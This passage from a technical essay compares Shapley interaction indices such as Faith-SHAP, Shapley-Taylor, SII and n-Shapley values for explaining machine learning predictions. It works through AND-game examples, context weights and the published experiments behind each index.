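where the sum runs over every set R that contains S and has a size r greater than ℓ. S keeps its own coefficient and also gets a part of every larger interaction that the explanation can't credit directly. For groups of size ℓ this part has the same sign as the interaction. For groups of size ℓ − 1 it has the opposite sign, and the signs keep alternating down to single features.

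The credits of the largest groups are weighted averages of discrete derivatives. The weight of a context T of size t is

p(ℓ, t) = (2ℓ − 1)!/((ℓ − 1)!)² × (ℓ + t − 1)!(n − t − 1)!/(n + ℓ − 1)!

These weights are positive and sum to 1. For a pair among four features at order 2, they are 3/10 on the empty context, 1/5 on each context of one other feature, and 3/10 on the context of both other features. Each lies between the corresponding SII and BII weights.

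In the integral form of Fujimoto and colleagues, every other feature is present with probability x. For Faith-SHAP, the density of x is proportional to x^(ℓ−1)(1 − x)^(ℓ−1), which is the distribution of the middle one of 2ℓ − 1 random arrival times. For pairs (ℓ = 2), x is the second of three arrival times, whereas Shapley-Taylor uses the first of two and the chaining index the last of two. As ℓ grows, x concentrates around 1/2 and the weights get closer to those of the Banzhaf interaction index (BII).

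Tsai and colleagues derive context weights only for the largest groups. Smaller groups have them too, because the index is linear, symmetric and satisfies the dummy axiom, but some are negative. For a single feature among four at order 2, the Möbius formula translates into these weights:

| Context | Weight on each | Number of contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 7/10 | 1 |
| One other feature | 2/15 | 3 |
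| Two other features | 1/30 | 3 |
| All three other features | −1/5 | 1 |

The weights still sum to 1. As with Shapley-Taylor, most of the weight is on the empty context, but Faith-SHAP also uses the other contexts, and a positive effect in the complete input lowers the feature's score.

### The four-feature AND game

In the four-feature AND game, only the full set has a non-zero Möbius coefficient, so the formula has just one term for each smaller group.

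| Maximum order | Each feature | Each pair | Each triple | Full set | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | – | – | – | 1 |
| 2 | −1/5 | 3/10 | – | – | 1 |
| 3 | 1/20 | −1/5 | 1/2 | – | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At order 2, Faith-SHAP assigns a = −1/5 to each of the four features and b = 3/10 to each of the six pairs. The features total −4/5 and the pairs total 9/5, which satisfies efficiency, as would any other a and b with 4a + 6b = 1.

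One can also find these numbers directly from the regression. The polynomial predicts a for a set of one feature, 2a + b for two and 3a + 3b for three, and the true value is 0 in each case. Replacing b with (1 − 4a)/6 and using the weights 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the total error is

a² + (8a + 1)²/48 + (2a + 1)²/4,

which is smallest at a = −1/5.

### Why the single features get negative credit

The single features get negative credits even though no feature ever lowers the output of the AND game. These offset the pairs' credits, which would otherwise make the predictions for incomplete sets too high. If the single features got nothing and each pair got 1/6, as under Shapley-Taylor, the prediction for a set of three features would be 1/2 instead of the true value of 0, because the set contains three pairs.

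| Features present | True value | Predicted from Shapley-Taylor credits | Predicted from Faith-SHAP credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.17 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The output stays at 0 until the last feature is added and then jumps to 1. A polynomial with only single-feature and pair terms can only approximate this jump with an upward curve. Higher pair credits make the curve steeper at the end, and negative single-feature credits keep the total at 1. Here the change roughly halves the weighted error but makes the prediction for single-feature sets worse.

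Any symmetric least-squares fit that matches the empty and full sets exactly gives single features negative credit in this game at order 2, whatever weights it uses. This is because lowering the single-feature credits slightly from 0 improves the predictions for sets of two and three, while adding negligible squared error on single-feature sets. Therefore, no choice of weights makes Shapley-Taylor a faithful index.

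The effect persists in larger AND games. With r features, each pair gets 6/(r(r + 1)) and each single feature gets −2(r − 2)/(r(r + 1)). As r grows, the single features' total approaches −2 and the pairs' total approaches 3. A user who ranked features by their individual credits would see many that appear harmful, even though all of them are indispensable to the model.

As in the fit with equal weights, a single feature's credit is only the predicted effect of adding it to the empty set. With t other features present, the predicted effect is −1/5 + 3t/10, which is negative only when t = 0. The credits convert into Shapley values in the same way as Shapley-Taylor's, which here gives −1/5 + 3 × 3/20 = 1/4. This conversion works for every game and order because the best single-feature fit to the polynomial is also the best single-feature fit to the game.

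In the table by order, a single feature's credit changes from 1/4 to −1/5, then to 1/20 and then to 0 as the maximum order rises. Two Faith-SHAP explanations of the same prediction are therefore hard to compare unless they have the same maximum order.

### Faith-Banzhaf

Tsai and colleagues prove a parallel theorem that replaces efficiency with generalized 2-efficiency. For games with at least three features, exactly one faithful index satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and generalized 2-efficiency. They call it Faith-Banzhaf, and it weights all subsets equally. Grabisch and colleagues had already given the coefficients, so only the derivation from axioms is new.

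The proof combines the two-parameter theorem with the older result that only BII satisfies generalized 2-efficiency and the other conditions. At order 1, the credits must be Banzhaf values, which requires a = 1/2 and b = 1/4. With two features, the weights are not unique because different weights produce the same Banzhaf values.

The version of generalized 2-efficiency in this theorem applies only to groups of the maximum size and fails for smaller ones. In the four-feature AND game at order 2, features 1 and 2 each have a Faith-Banzhaf credit of −1/4, for a sum of −1/2, but the single player formed by merging them has a credit of −1/4. The pair credits are BII values and do add up.

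The choice between the two indices depends on whether the explanation must match the model's output on the complete input exactly, as Faith-SHAP does. Faith-Banzhaf gives that input no more weight than any other subset, and its constant term can differ from v(∅). Equal weighting seems odd for explaining one particular prediction, since it treats that prediction as one data point among 2^n, but it may be the more natural choice for studying how the model responds when parts of the input disappear.

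### Film reviews

Tsai and colleagues applied Faith-SHAP to BERT, a 2018 language model that they used to classify IMDB film reviews. The model received only the first two sentences of each review and classified 82% of the test reviews correctly. The value of a set of words was the model's predicted probability that the review was positive after all other words were deleted. They set the maximum order to 2, sampled 4,000 subsets per text and estimated the credits with lasso regression, which pulls small coefficients to zero.

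They picked out these pairs as interesting:

| Words | Pair credit in the main text | Pair credit in the appendix | Single credits in the appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Never forgot" | 0.818 | 0.818 | −0.163 and −0.254 |
| "only good" | −0.375 | −0.243 | "good": 0.176 |
| "headache instead" | 0.396 | 0.252 | −0.205 and −0.321 |
| "appalling waste" | 0.357 | 0.257 | −0.251 and −0.345 |
| "blown away" | 0.283 | 0.293 | "blown": 0.146 |

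"Never forgot" comes from a viewer who had remembered a film for years. Each word has negative credit individually, but the pair has strongly positive credit. "Only good" appears in a sentence about the only good element of a poor film. "Headache" and "instead" each push the prediction towards a negative review, and their positive pair credit corrects for counting the overlapping evidence twice.

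The pair credits fit the sentences well, but the single credits are harder to interpret. Given the AND game, the negative credit for "Never" does not necessarily mean that the word lowers the predicted probability on average. Adding half of each listed pair credit to the word's own credit gives about +0.19. The negative credit could come from how BERT treats the word by itself, from the shape of the polynomial, or from both.

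The pairs alone also give little reason to prefer Faith-SHAP to the older indices. Shapley-Taylor ranks the same pair first in all five reviews, and SII does in four. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that the three indices find similar interactions. They see Faith-SHAP's advantage in its scores for single words, since Shapley-Taylor scores a word using a text that contains only that word, and SII's single-word and pair scores are not parts of the same total.

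These 2022 examples come from five selected sentences and one small model, so they are best treated as illustrations. The main text and the appendix describe the same settings but give different credits for four of the five pairs. Random sampling could explain the differences, in which case 4,000 subsets were too few for stable numbers.

### Is Faith-SHAP the natural extension of the Shapley value?

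Tsai and colleagues present Faith-SHAP as the natural generalization of the Shapley value to groups, because it is the only faithful index that satisfies the original four axioms. They say that Shapley-Taylor also satisfies all four, and so does any mixture of the two indices. Their average, for example, gives each feature −1/10 and each pair 7/30 in the AND game. Infinitely many indices therefore satisfy the axioms, and faithfulness selects Faith-SHAP from among them, just as the interaction distribution axiom selects Shapley-Taylor.

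Their case therefore depends on whether faithfulness is a better extra requirement than the others. On a conference poster, Tsai and colleagues wrote that the recursive axiom behind SII has "almost no physical meaning". Faithfulness clearly has a meaning, and it has a practical benefit that the competing axioms lack, because anyone can delete some features, run the model and compare its output with what the credits predict. Faithfulness also doesn't fix in advance which groups should get the credit for a large interaction.

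The least-squares fit is only one of several properties of the Shapley value that could be extended to groups. Shapley-Taylor extends the random arrival of features, and SII extends the comparison between a feature's presence and its absence. All of these lead to the same value for single features, so that case gives no reason to prefer one. Faithfulness also has drawbacks, namely negative credits in the AND game and single-feature credits that change with every increase in the order. *SHAP-IQ*, which appeared after the Faith-SHAP preprint, still called the definition of a unique Shapley interaction index an open research question and listed three proposals with different axioms.

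I find the claim convincing only when a short formula has to stand in for the model on inputs with missing features.

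## Making Shapley interactions add up, 2018 to 2023

Shapley-Taylor and Faith-SHAP replace the Shapley interaction index (SII) with indices designed to add up to the prediction. Another option is to keep SII for the largest groups and correct the credits of smaller groups so that the total matches the prediction. This approach reached machine learning slightly earlier than the other two, through software for explaining decision trees.

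### SHAP interaction values

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, wanted to separate each feature's own effect from its interactions in models that combine many decision trees. They arrange the credits for one prediction in a matrix with a row and a column for every feature. The cell for two different features i and j contains half of the pair's SII:

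Φ(i, j) = SII({i, j})/2

Each pair has two cells, so together they contain the whole SII. The diagonal cell contains the feature's main effect, which is its Shapley value minus all the halves in its row:

Φ(i, i) = φ(i) − Σ Φ(i, j), summed over all other features j.

Each row therefore sums to a Shapley value, and the whole matrix sums to v(N) − v(∅).

One of their examples is a tree that outputs a risk of 80 for a patient with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. Each of its four leaves holds a quarter of the cases, so the expected output is 20 when neither symptom is known, 40 when one is known to be present and 80 when both are. Each symptom adds 20 if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 30. The joint effect is 80 − 40 − 40 + 20 = 20, and each of the pair's two cells gets half of it, 10.

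| | Fever | Cough | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Cough | 10 | 20 | 30 |

The main effects are not zero, even though the tree is an AND, because either symptom alone raises the expected output. In a second tree, a cough adds 10 to the output, which raises cough's main effect to 25 and leaves the other three cells the same. The main effect rises by 5 instead of 10 because half of the cases have a cough, so the starting expectation also rises by 5.

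Lundberg and colleagues asked 34 people to divide the 60 points in the first tree between the two symptoms, and most favoured an equal split. This supports the row sums of 30 each, but not any particular division of each sum between main effects and interaction.

The split is less natural when a model has interactions among more than two features. In the four-feature AND game, each feature has a Shapley value of 1/4 and each pair has an SII of 1/3. Halving each pair's SII gives every row three cells of 1/6, so the main effect is 1/4 − 3/6 = −1/4. Dhamdhere and colleagues objected to such negative main effects when they compared Shapley-Taylor with SII.

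These values became practical to compute because an algorithm can use the structure of trees. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) estimates that general-purpose sampling would have needed more than three years of processor time to compute accurate interaction values for its kidney-disease data.

### n-Shapley values

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, extended the correction to groups of any size. They call the results n-Shapley values, where n is the maximum order (written ℓ here), not the number of features. Later papers also call them n-SII or k-SII.

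The definition starts from the Shapley values at order 1 and raises the order one step at a time. At order ℓ, a group S of size s has the credit

- Φ_ℓ(S) = SII(S), if s = ℓ
- Φ_ℓ(S) = Φ_(ℓ−1)(S) + B_(ℓ−s) × Σ SII(L), summed over all L of size ℓ that contain S, if s < ℓ.

The constants B are the Bernoulli numbers, which begin B₀ = 1, B₁ = −1/2, B₂ = 1/6, B₃ = 0, B₄ = −1/30. At order 2, a single feature gets its Shapley value minus half the SII of each pair that contains it. This value is the feature's main effect in the matrix of Lundberg and colleagues.

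The Bernoulli numbers keep the total constant. Raising the order to ℓ gives each group L of size ℓ a new credit, SII(L), so the credits of the smaller groups inside L must together fall by SII(L). A pair contains two single features, so 1 + 2B₁ = 0 and B₁ = −1/2. A triple contains three pairs and three single features, so 1 + 3B₁ + 3B₂ = 0 and B₂ = 1/6. Each higher order determines the next Bernoulli number in the same way.

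*KernelSHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) describes the Bernoulli numbers as the only weights that make the index efficient, which is true only if the correction depends solely on the difference in size between L and the smaller group. Without that restriction, one could, for example, subtract a third of each triple's SII from each of its three pairs and leave the single features unchanged, and the credits would still add up.

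A better argument for the Bernoulli numbers is that they preserve SII. If we treat the credits as the coefficients of a polynomial of degree ℓ, as in the Faith-SHAP fit, that polynomial has the same SII as the original game for every group of up to ℓ features. The polynomial is the only one of degree ℓ that does, apart from changes to its constant. The credits add up because the SII of a single feature is its Shapley value.

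### The four-feature AND game

The recursion turns this game's SII values, which are 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1 for groups of one to four features, into these credits:

| Maximum order | Each feature | Each pair | Each triple | Full set | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | – | – | – | 1 |
| 2 | −1/4 | 1/3 | – | – | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | −1/6 | 1/2 | – | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At order 2, the values for the four features sum to −1 and those for the six pairs sum to 2. At order 4, only the full set has a nonzero value, because the n-Shapley values equal the Möbius coefficients when the maximum order equals the number of features. Shapley-Taylor and Faith-SHAP also equal the Möbius coefficients at that order, and all three indices equal the Shapley values at order 1, so they can differ only at the orders in between.

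At those orders, a group S keeps its own Möbius coefficient and gets a share of every larger set R, of size r > ℓ, that contains it. The weight on m(R) is

Σ C(r − s, k) × B_k/(r − s − k + 1), summed over k from 0 to ℓ − s.

(The paper prints C(ℓ − s, k) in place of C(r − s, k), which doesn't follow from its derivation.)

For a three-feature AND at order 2, the formula gives each single feature 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6 and each pair 1/2, and Faith-SHAP gives the same credits. The two indices agree on every three-feature game at every order, so no example that small can show which one a program has computed. They differ from four features on. For a four-feature AND at order 2, the formula gives each single feature −1/4 and each pair 1/3, while Faith-SHAP gives −1/5 and 3/10.

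The gap grows quickly with the size of the AND. For r features at order 2, each single feature has an n-Shapley value of 1/r − 1/2 and each pair has 1/(r − 1). With 20 features, the single features total −9 and the pairs total 10, while the Faith-SHAP totals are about −1.7 and 2.7. The table shows the output each set of credits predicts when only some of the 20 features are present.

| Features present | True value | Predicted from n-Shapley values | Predicted from Faith-SHAP credits |
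|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.45 | −0.09 |
| 10 | 0 | −2.13 | −0.21 |
| 19 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The n-Shapley values do better when just one feature is missing, but they are far off when half are. Fumagalli and colleagues give a formula that explains why. The prediction at order 2 is the sum of the Shapley values of the features present, minus half the sum of the SII values of all pairs with one feature present and one absent. With 10 of 20 features present, there are 100 such pairs, and the prediction is 10/20 − 100/38 = −2.13.

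They also prove that the pair values of SII solve a weighted least-squares problem of their own, and after numerical checks they conjecture the same for larger groups. The n-Shapley values at order 2 are therefore also a best fit, but under different weights from Faith-SHAP's.

Fumagalli and colleagues count it as an advantage that SII doesn't depend on the maximum order, whereas Faith-SHAP needs a new solution at every order. This makes n-Shapley values easy to update, since the earlier SII values remain valid, but it doesn't make the explanations easier to compare. In the four-feature AND game, a single feature's n-Shapley value goes from 1/4 to −1/4 to 0 as the maximum order rises, and readers see these values rather than the SII values used to compute them.

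### Recovering additive models

A generalized additive model (GAM) is a sum of separate functions of the features, such as one curve for age plus another for blood pressure. A GAM of order ℓ can also include functions of up to ℓ features. If ℓ is small, people can plot these functions and read them directly, so GAMs have a reputation as interpretable models.

Bordt and von Luxburg prove that if the model is a GAM of order ℓ, its n-Shapley values of order ℓ are the values of its component functions at the input. The theorem requires one of two conditions on how v treats missing features:

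- v uses marginal averaging, or
- v uses conditional averaging and the features are statistically independent.

The proof shows that all Möbius coefficients of sets larger than ℓ are zero. For each component function, any such set R contains at least one feature that the function doesn't use. Under either condition, learning that feature's value leaves the component's average unchanged, so the terms with and without it cancel in the alternating sum for m(R). Since larger sets have no nonzero coefficients to share out, each group's credit is its own coefficient.

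The result can fail under conditional averaging when features are correlated. Take the model x₁ + x₂ with jointly normal features that have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.5. If both features equal 1, learning either one raises the expected output from 0 to 1.5, because the other's expected value is then 0.5. The full output is 2, so the pair gets 2 − 1.5 − 1.5 = −1. The order-2 explanation therefore contains a strong negative interaction, although the model has none. Marginal averaging gives each feature 1 and the pair 0.

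The theorem does not necessarily recover the components that the modeller wrote down. The same function usually has many decompositions, because moving part of an interaction into the main effects leaves their sum unchanged. The choice of v selects one decomposition, and Bordt and von Luxburg show that each decomposition corresponds to exactly one v, provided that v(N) is the prediction and v(T) depends only on the values of the features in T.

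The theorem also covers Shapley-Taylor and Faith-SHAP, so it gives no reason to prefer n-Shapley values to either of them. In practice, it helps in choosing the maximum order, because raising the order past the size of the model's largest interaction leaves the credits unchanged. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, in *Beyond TreeSHAP*, computed credits up to order 7 for one prediction about a German loan applicant and found almost nothing at orders 6 and 7. Bordt and von Luxburg found interactions of much higher order in a random forest that predicted income from ten features, so an explanation of that model that stopped at pairs would have to fold a lot of higher-order interaction into them.

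Estimating high-order interactions also requires very accurate values of v. To test this, Bordt and von Luxburg used checkerboard functions, which contain a single interaction among a chosen number of features, and estimated v from up to a million samples. They measured three-way interactions precisely, but they could detect a seven-way interaction without measuring it well. Small samples also produced lower-order effects that weren't there.

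### Three meanings of "Shapley interaction"

Papers and software use "Shapley interaction" and similar names for SII, for the halved values in the matrix and for the corrected n-Shapley values. The introductory page of shapiq uses "Shapley interaction values" for k-SII, and the documentation of its tree algorithm uses the same phrase for a program that can return either SII or k-SII. Lundberg and colleagues' Python package, SHAP, prints the halved values. One example in its documentation shows 0.25 in two cells for a pair whose full interaction is 0.5.

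In the original paper, Lundberg and colleagues describe an entry as the difference between feature i's SHAP value when j is present and when j is absent. By the recursive axiom, that difference is the full SII, but their formula gives half of it.

The table gives the conversions, with the four-feature AND game as a check.

| Reported values | Single feature in the AND game | Pair in the AND game | How to get the pair's SII |
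|---|---|---|---|
| SII | 1/4 | 1/3 | Multiply by 1 |
| SHAP interaction values | −1/4 | 1/6 in each of two cells | Multiply one cell by 2 |
| n-Shapley values, order 2 | −1/4 | 1/3 | Multiply by 1 |
| n-Shapley values, order 3 | 0 | −1/6 | Add half the credit of each triple that contains the pair |

A group's SII is its own n-Shapley value, plus 1/2 of the n-Shapley value of each group that contains it and has one more member, plus 1/3 of the value of each with two more members, and so on up to the maximum order. Because these fractions differ, no single factor converts n-Shapley values to SII above order 2.

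The factor of two can change which effects look important. Nohara, Inoguchi and colleagues (2022), in *Explanation of Machine Learning Models of Colon Cancer Using SHAP*, ranked main effects and pairs by how much their credits varied across 29,080 patients. They used full Shapley-Taylor pair credits, and the interaction of age with triglycerides ranked fourth, at 0.083. If they had halved the pair credits, it would have dropped to seventh, below the main effects of body mass index, smoking and sex.

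Nohara and colleagues rejected the interaction values of Lundberg and colleagues because, they write, these recover neither the main effects nor the interactions of a model whose only interactions are between pairs of features. They are wrong about the main effects. By their own formula, a feature's SHAP value is its main effect plus half of each interaction it takes part in, so subtracting those halves leaves exactly the main effect. The values for pairs are half the size of the interactions, and doubling them corrects this. Shapley-Taylor could still have given different results for their trained model, which may have contained interactions among three or more features.

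Running a program on a two-feature AND game with v(∅) = 0 shows whether it returns SII, the SHAP matrix or n-Shapley values of order 2. SII gives 1/2 for each feature and 1 for the pair. The SHAP matrix has 0 on the diagonal and 1/2 in the other two cells. The n-Shapley values are 0 for each feature and 1 for the pair.

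## The weights side by side

All the indices add up the same joint effects, so their weights fit in one table. Gevaert and Saeys reduce any explanation method that works by removing features to three choices: which behaviour of the model to explain, how to remove features, and which constants to use when adding up the results. The value function v fixes the first two, so indices applied to the same v can differ only in their constants.

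The table gives these constants for the largest groups in an explanation, those with ℓ members. Every index in the table satisfies the linearity, symmetry and dummy axioms.

| Index | Weight on a context of size t | Möbius weight of a set of size r | Distribution of x | Other axioms met | Do values change with ℓ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SII | 1/((n − ℓ + 1) × C(n − ℓ, t)) | 1/(r − ℓ + 1) | Uniform | Recursive axiom | No |
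| n-Shapley values | As SII | As SII | Uniform | Efficiency | Yes |
| BII | 1/2^(n−ℓ) | 1/2^(r−ℓ) | Always 1/2 | Recursive axiom, generalized 2-efficiency | No |
| Faith-Banzhaf | As BII | As BII | Always 1/2 | Faithfulness, generalized 2-efficiency at size ℓ | Yes |
| Shapley-Taylor | ℓ/(n × C(n − 1, t)) | 1/C(r, ℓ) | Density ℓ(1 − x)^(ℓ−1) | Efficiency, interaction distribution | Yes |
| Faith-SHAP | (2ℓ − 1)!/((ℓ − 1)!)² × (ℓ + t − 1)!(n − t − 1)!/(n + ℓ − 1)! | C(2ℓ − 1, ℓ)/C(r + ℓ − 1, ℓ) | Beta(ℓ, ℓ) | Efficiency, faithfulness | Yes |

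Beta(ℓ, ℓ) has density proportional to x^(ℓ−1)(1 − x)^(ℓ−1). At ℓ = 1, this density and the Shapley-Taylor density are both uniform, which is why SII, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-SHAP all reduce to the Shapley value.

For groups smaller than ℓ, SII and BII keep the same formulas, with the group's own size in place of ℓ. Shapley-Taylor puts all the weight on the empty context. The other three have some negative weights at these sizes, so no probability distribution for x can produce them.

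Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) also list both forms of the SII and BII weights in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* and note that the Möbius form is simpler.

The context weights are a good way to check which index a paper's formula defines. For a pair among four features, the formula that Gevaert and Saeys print for SII gives weights of 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2 on contexts of zero, one and two features. The correct SII weights are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3. The printed formula is correct for single features, but for larger groups it gives the chaining index.

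### Which contexts count most

With 11 features, each pair leaves nine others, so its context can contain from zero to nine features. The table shows how much of the total weight falls on each context size.

| Index | No others | One | Two to seven | Eight | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SII | 10% | 10% | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| BII, Faith-Banzhaf | 0.2% | 1.8% | 96.1% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Shapley-Taylor | 18.2% | 16.4% | 60.0% | 3.6% | 1.8% |
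| Faith-SHAP | 4.5% | 8.2% | 74.5% | 8.2% | 4.5% |

SII gives every context size the same total weight. BII and Faith-Banzhaf put almost all their weight on mid-sized contexts, and this concentration increases as features are added. With 100 other features, 96% of the weight is on contexts of 40 to 60 features. Shapley-Taylor puts more weight on small contexts. Faith-SHAP puts more on mid-sized ones, but is much less concentrated there than BII.

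The context weights in the Faith-SHAP row are different from the weights in the regression behind the index. The regression weights set how much the polynomial's error on each input counts, and they are largest for nearly empty and nearly complete inputs. The context weights result from solving that regression, so they need not follow the same pattern. Even at order 1, where the result is the Shapley value, they are less concentrated at the extremes than the regression weights.

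The Shapley-Taylor and Faith-SHAP weights differ more as the maximum order ℓ increases. Under the Shapley-Taylor distribution, the average probability that another feature is present is 1/(ℓ + 1), which is a third for pairs, a quarter for triples and a sixth for groups of five. Under Faith-SHAP, the average is always a half, and the distribution narrows around that value as ℓ increases.

None of these indices puts most of its weight on inputs with nearly all features present, although those inputs are the most similar to the one being explained. An analyst who cares mainly about such inputs would do better with the chaining index or with a weighted Banzhaf index that includes each feature with high probability.

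The two end columns also show how each index treats AND and OR. In an AND game with 11 features, a pair has a joint effect of 1 when all nine others are present and 0 otherwise. In an OR game of the same size, it has a joint effect of −1 when no others are present and 0 otherwise. The pair's credit is therefore 0.1 for the AND and −0.1 for the OR under SII, 0.045 and −0.045 under Faith-SHAP, and 0.002 and −0.002 under BII. Shapley-Taylor gives 0.018 for the AND and −0.182 for the OR, which is ten times as large in magnitude.

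Shapley-Taylor explanations will therefore tend to show groups of substitutes much more clearly than long conjunctions. This may partly explain why Dhamdhere and colleagues found mostly substitutes among the influential pairs in their house-price model.

### How credit for a large interaction fades

When r features interact and the explanation includes no interactions larger than pairs, each pair of those features gets the Möbius weight for size r, which is the average of x^(r−2).

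| Index | r = 3 | r = 4 | r = 5 | r = 11 | One pair, any r | All pairs together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SII | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/10 | 1/(r − 1) | r/2 |
| BII | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/512 | 1/2^(r−2) | r(r − 1)/2^(r−1) |
| Shapley-Taylor | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/10 | 1/55 | 2/(r(r − 1)) | 1 |
| Faith-SHAP | 1/2 | 3/10 | 1/5 | 1/22 | 6/(r(r + 1)) | 3(r − 1)/(r + 1) |

For large r, x^(r−2) is close to zero unless x is close to 1, so how fast the credit shrinks depends on the distribution near x = 1. The uniform density of SII doesn't fall near x = 1, and the credit shrinks roughly as 1/r. The Shapley-Taylor density for pairs, 2(1 − x), falls to zero at x = 1, so the credit shrinks as 1/r². The Faith-SHAP density, 6x(1 − x), also falls to zero but is about three times as high as the Shapley-Taylor density near x = 1, so its credit shrinks at the same rate and stays nearly three times as large.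 BII puts no weight near x = 1, and its credit halves with every additional member.

This can change which pairs an analyst notices. Suppose a fraud model has a rule that adds 1 to the score when eleven conditions all hold, and that two unrelated features add 0.05 when both are present. Every index gives the unrelated pair exactly 0.05. Under SII, each of the 55 pairs inside the rule gets 0.1 and ranks above the unrelated pair. Under the other indices, the rule's pairs all rank below it, although the rule affects the score twenty times as much. BII gives each of them only 0.002, which would be easy to mistake for estimation noise.

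A reader can't tell from the 55 pair credits alone that they come from a single rule, because eleven features that interacted only in pairs, by the same amount for each pair, would produce the same credits.

Under an efficient index, if the pairs' total in the last column exceeds 1, the single features' total must be negative by the same amount. For the eleven-condition rule, the single features total −1.5 under Faith-SHAP, or −0.136 per condition, which is three times a pair's credit in magnitude.

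The Faith-SHAP credits still offset each other at order 3. For the same rule, they total 5.8 for triples, −6.2 for pairs and 1.4 for single features. As the rule gets longer, these totals approach 10, −12 and 3.

### A team of eleven people

Tsai and colleagues compare the indices on a game in which eleven people can work on a task. One person alone achieves nothing. In a team of two or more, each person contributes 1, but each pair has a probability p of not cooperating, which lowers the team's value by 1. A team S of two or more people is therefore worth |S| − p × C(|S|, 2), where |S| is the number of people in it.

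They argue that a sensible explanation should give each person about 1 and each pair about −p. At order 1, every index gives each person about 0.5 when p = 0.1 and about 0 when p = 0.2. At order 2, they report these credits:

| Index | Each person, p = 0.1 | Each pair, p = 0.1 | Each person, p = 0.2 | Each pair, p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faith-SHAP | 0.95 | −0.091 | 0.95 | −0.191 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
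| SII | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| BII | 0.51 | −0.113 | 0.009 | −0.213 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | 1.08 | −0.113 | 1.08 | −0.213 |

At p = 0.1, a pair's credit is positive under Shapley-Taylor, zero under SII and negative under the other three. The pair's joint effect depends only on how many other people are present:

- With nobody else present, the two form a working team where neither could work alone, so the joint effect is (2 − p) − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2 − p.
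- With one other person present, it is (3 − 3p) − 2(2 − p) + 0 = −1 − p, because either of them would have been enough to get the work started.
- With two or more others present, it is −p.

Write P(0) and P(1) for the total weights on contexts of zero and one other person. The pair's credit is then

(2 − p) P(0) + (−1 − p) P(1) − p (1 − P(0) − P(1)) = 2P(0) − P(1) − p.

For Shapley-Taylor, P(0) is 10/55 and P(1) is 9/55, so the credit is 20/55 − 9/55 − p = 0.2 − p, or 0.1 when p = 0.1. The same calculation gives 0.1 − p for SII, 0.009 − p for Faith-SHAP and −0.014 − p for BII. The signs differ because the indices put different weights on the moment when the team starts to work, and Shapley-Taylor's weight is large enough for that moment to outweigh the friction between members of larger teams.

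At p = 0.2, the friction cancels the full team's output, so v(N) = 0. Each person is also worth nothing alone, so Shapley-Taylor has nothing to distribute and gives everyone zero, even though a team of five or six is worth 3. Tsai and colleagues see this as the clearest sign that an index's values can sum to v(N) and still describe a game badly.

The credits also differ in how well they predict the output of smaller teams. When p = 0.1, six people produce 4.5. The Faith-SHAP credits predict 4.36, and the Faith-Banzhaf credits, with their constant term, predict 4.52. The Shapley-Taylor credits predict 1.5. But for one person working alone, Shapley-Taylor correctly predicts 0, while Faith-SHAP predicts 0.95.

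Faith-SHAP's proponents chose this game, and it suits their index very well. The formula |S| − p × C(|S|, 2) is a polynomial of degree 2, and the game departs from it on only 11 of the 2,048 teams, those with one member. So few exceptions barely affect a least-squares fit, but Shapley-Taylor takes its single-feature credits from exactly those 11 teams. The two values of p are also the ones at which the pair credits of SII and Shapley-Taylor are zero.

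With fewer people, Faith-SHAP's pair credit can have the wrong sign by the standard in the Faith-SHAP paper. In a five-person version of the game, the pair credit is 0.1 − p, which is positive when p = 0.05.

The comparison also puts SII at a disadvantage, because Tsai and colleagues add up its raw credits as if they were coefficients of a polynomial. When p = 0.2, the raw credits predict −1.5 for a team of six that produces 3. The n-Shapley values, which correct SII so that the credits add up, predict 1.5. This removes two thirds of the error but is still much less accurate than the Faith-SHAP prediction of 2.86.

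Dhamdhere and colleagues had also chosen an example, the linear model with one three-way product, that suited Shapley-Taylor. Faith-SHAP would not give each feature in that model the credit of 1 that they wanted. Such examples show how an index behaves, but they can't establish which behaviour is correct.

Tsai and colleagues also mistakenly describe the eleven-person game as having no interactions larger than pairs. Every triple has a Möbius coefficient of −3, every group of four has 4, and the pattern continues with alternating signs up to −11 for the full team. These coefficients come only from the 11 one-person teams. They largely cancel in the pair credits, so large Möbius coefficients do not by themselves mean that pairs describe a game poorly.

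### Rules for sharing out pure interactions

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn describe each method by how it treats a pure interaction, a function that depends on every feature in a group and is zero whenever any of them is at its baseline. Any model can be written as a sum of pure interactions in exactly one way. For the model 3 + x₁² + sin x₂ + x₁x₂², with a baseline of zero, the pure interactions are the constant 3, x₁² for feature 1, sin x₂ for feature 2, and x₁x₂² for the pair. Their values at a particular input are the Möbius coefficients.

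Under this view, the axioms limit how a method may share out each pure interaction:

| Requirement | Limit on the sharing |
|---|---|
| Linearity | The method shares out each pure interaction separately and adds the results |
| Dummy | Only groups inside the interacting set can get a share |
| Symmetry | Groups of the same size inside the set get equal shares |
| Efficiency | The shares sum to the whole interaction |
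| Baseline test | An interaction of up to ℓ features goes entirely to its own group |
| Interaction distribution | In addition to the baseline test, a larger interaction goes only to groups of size ℓ |

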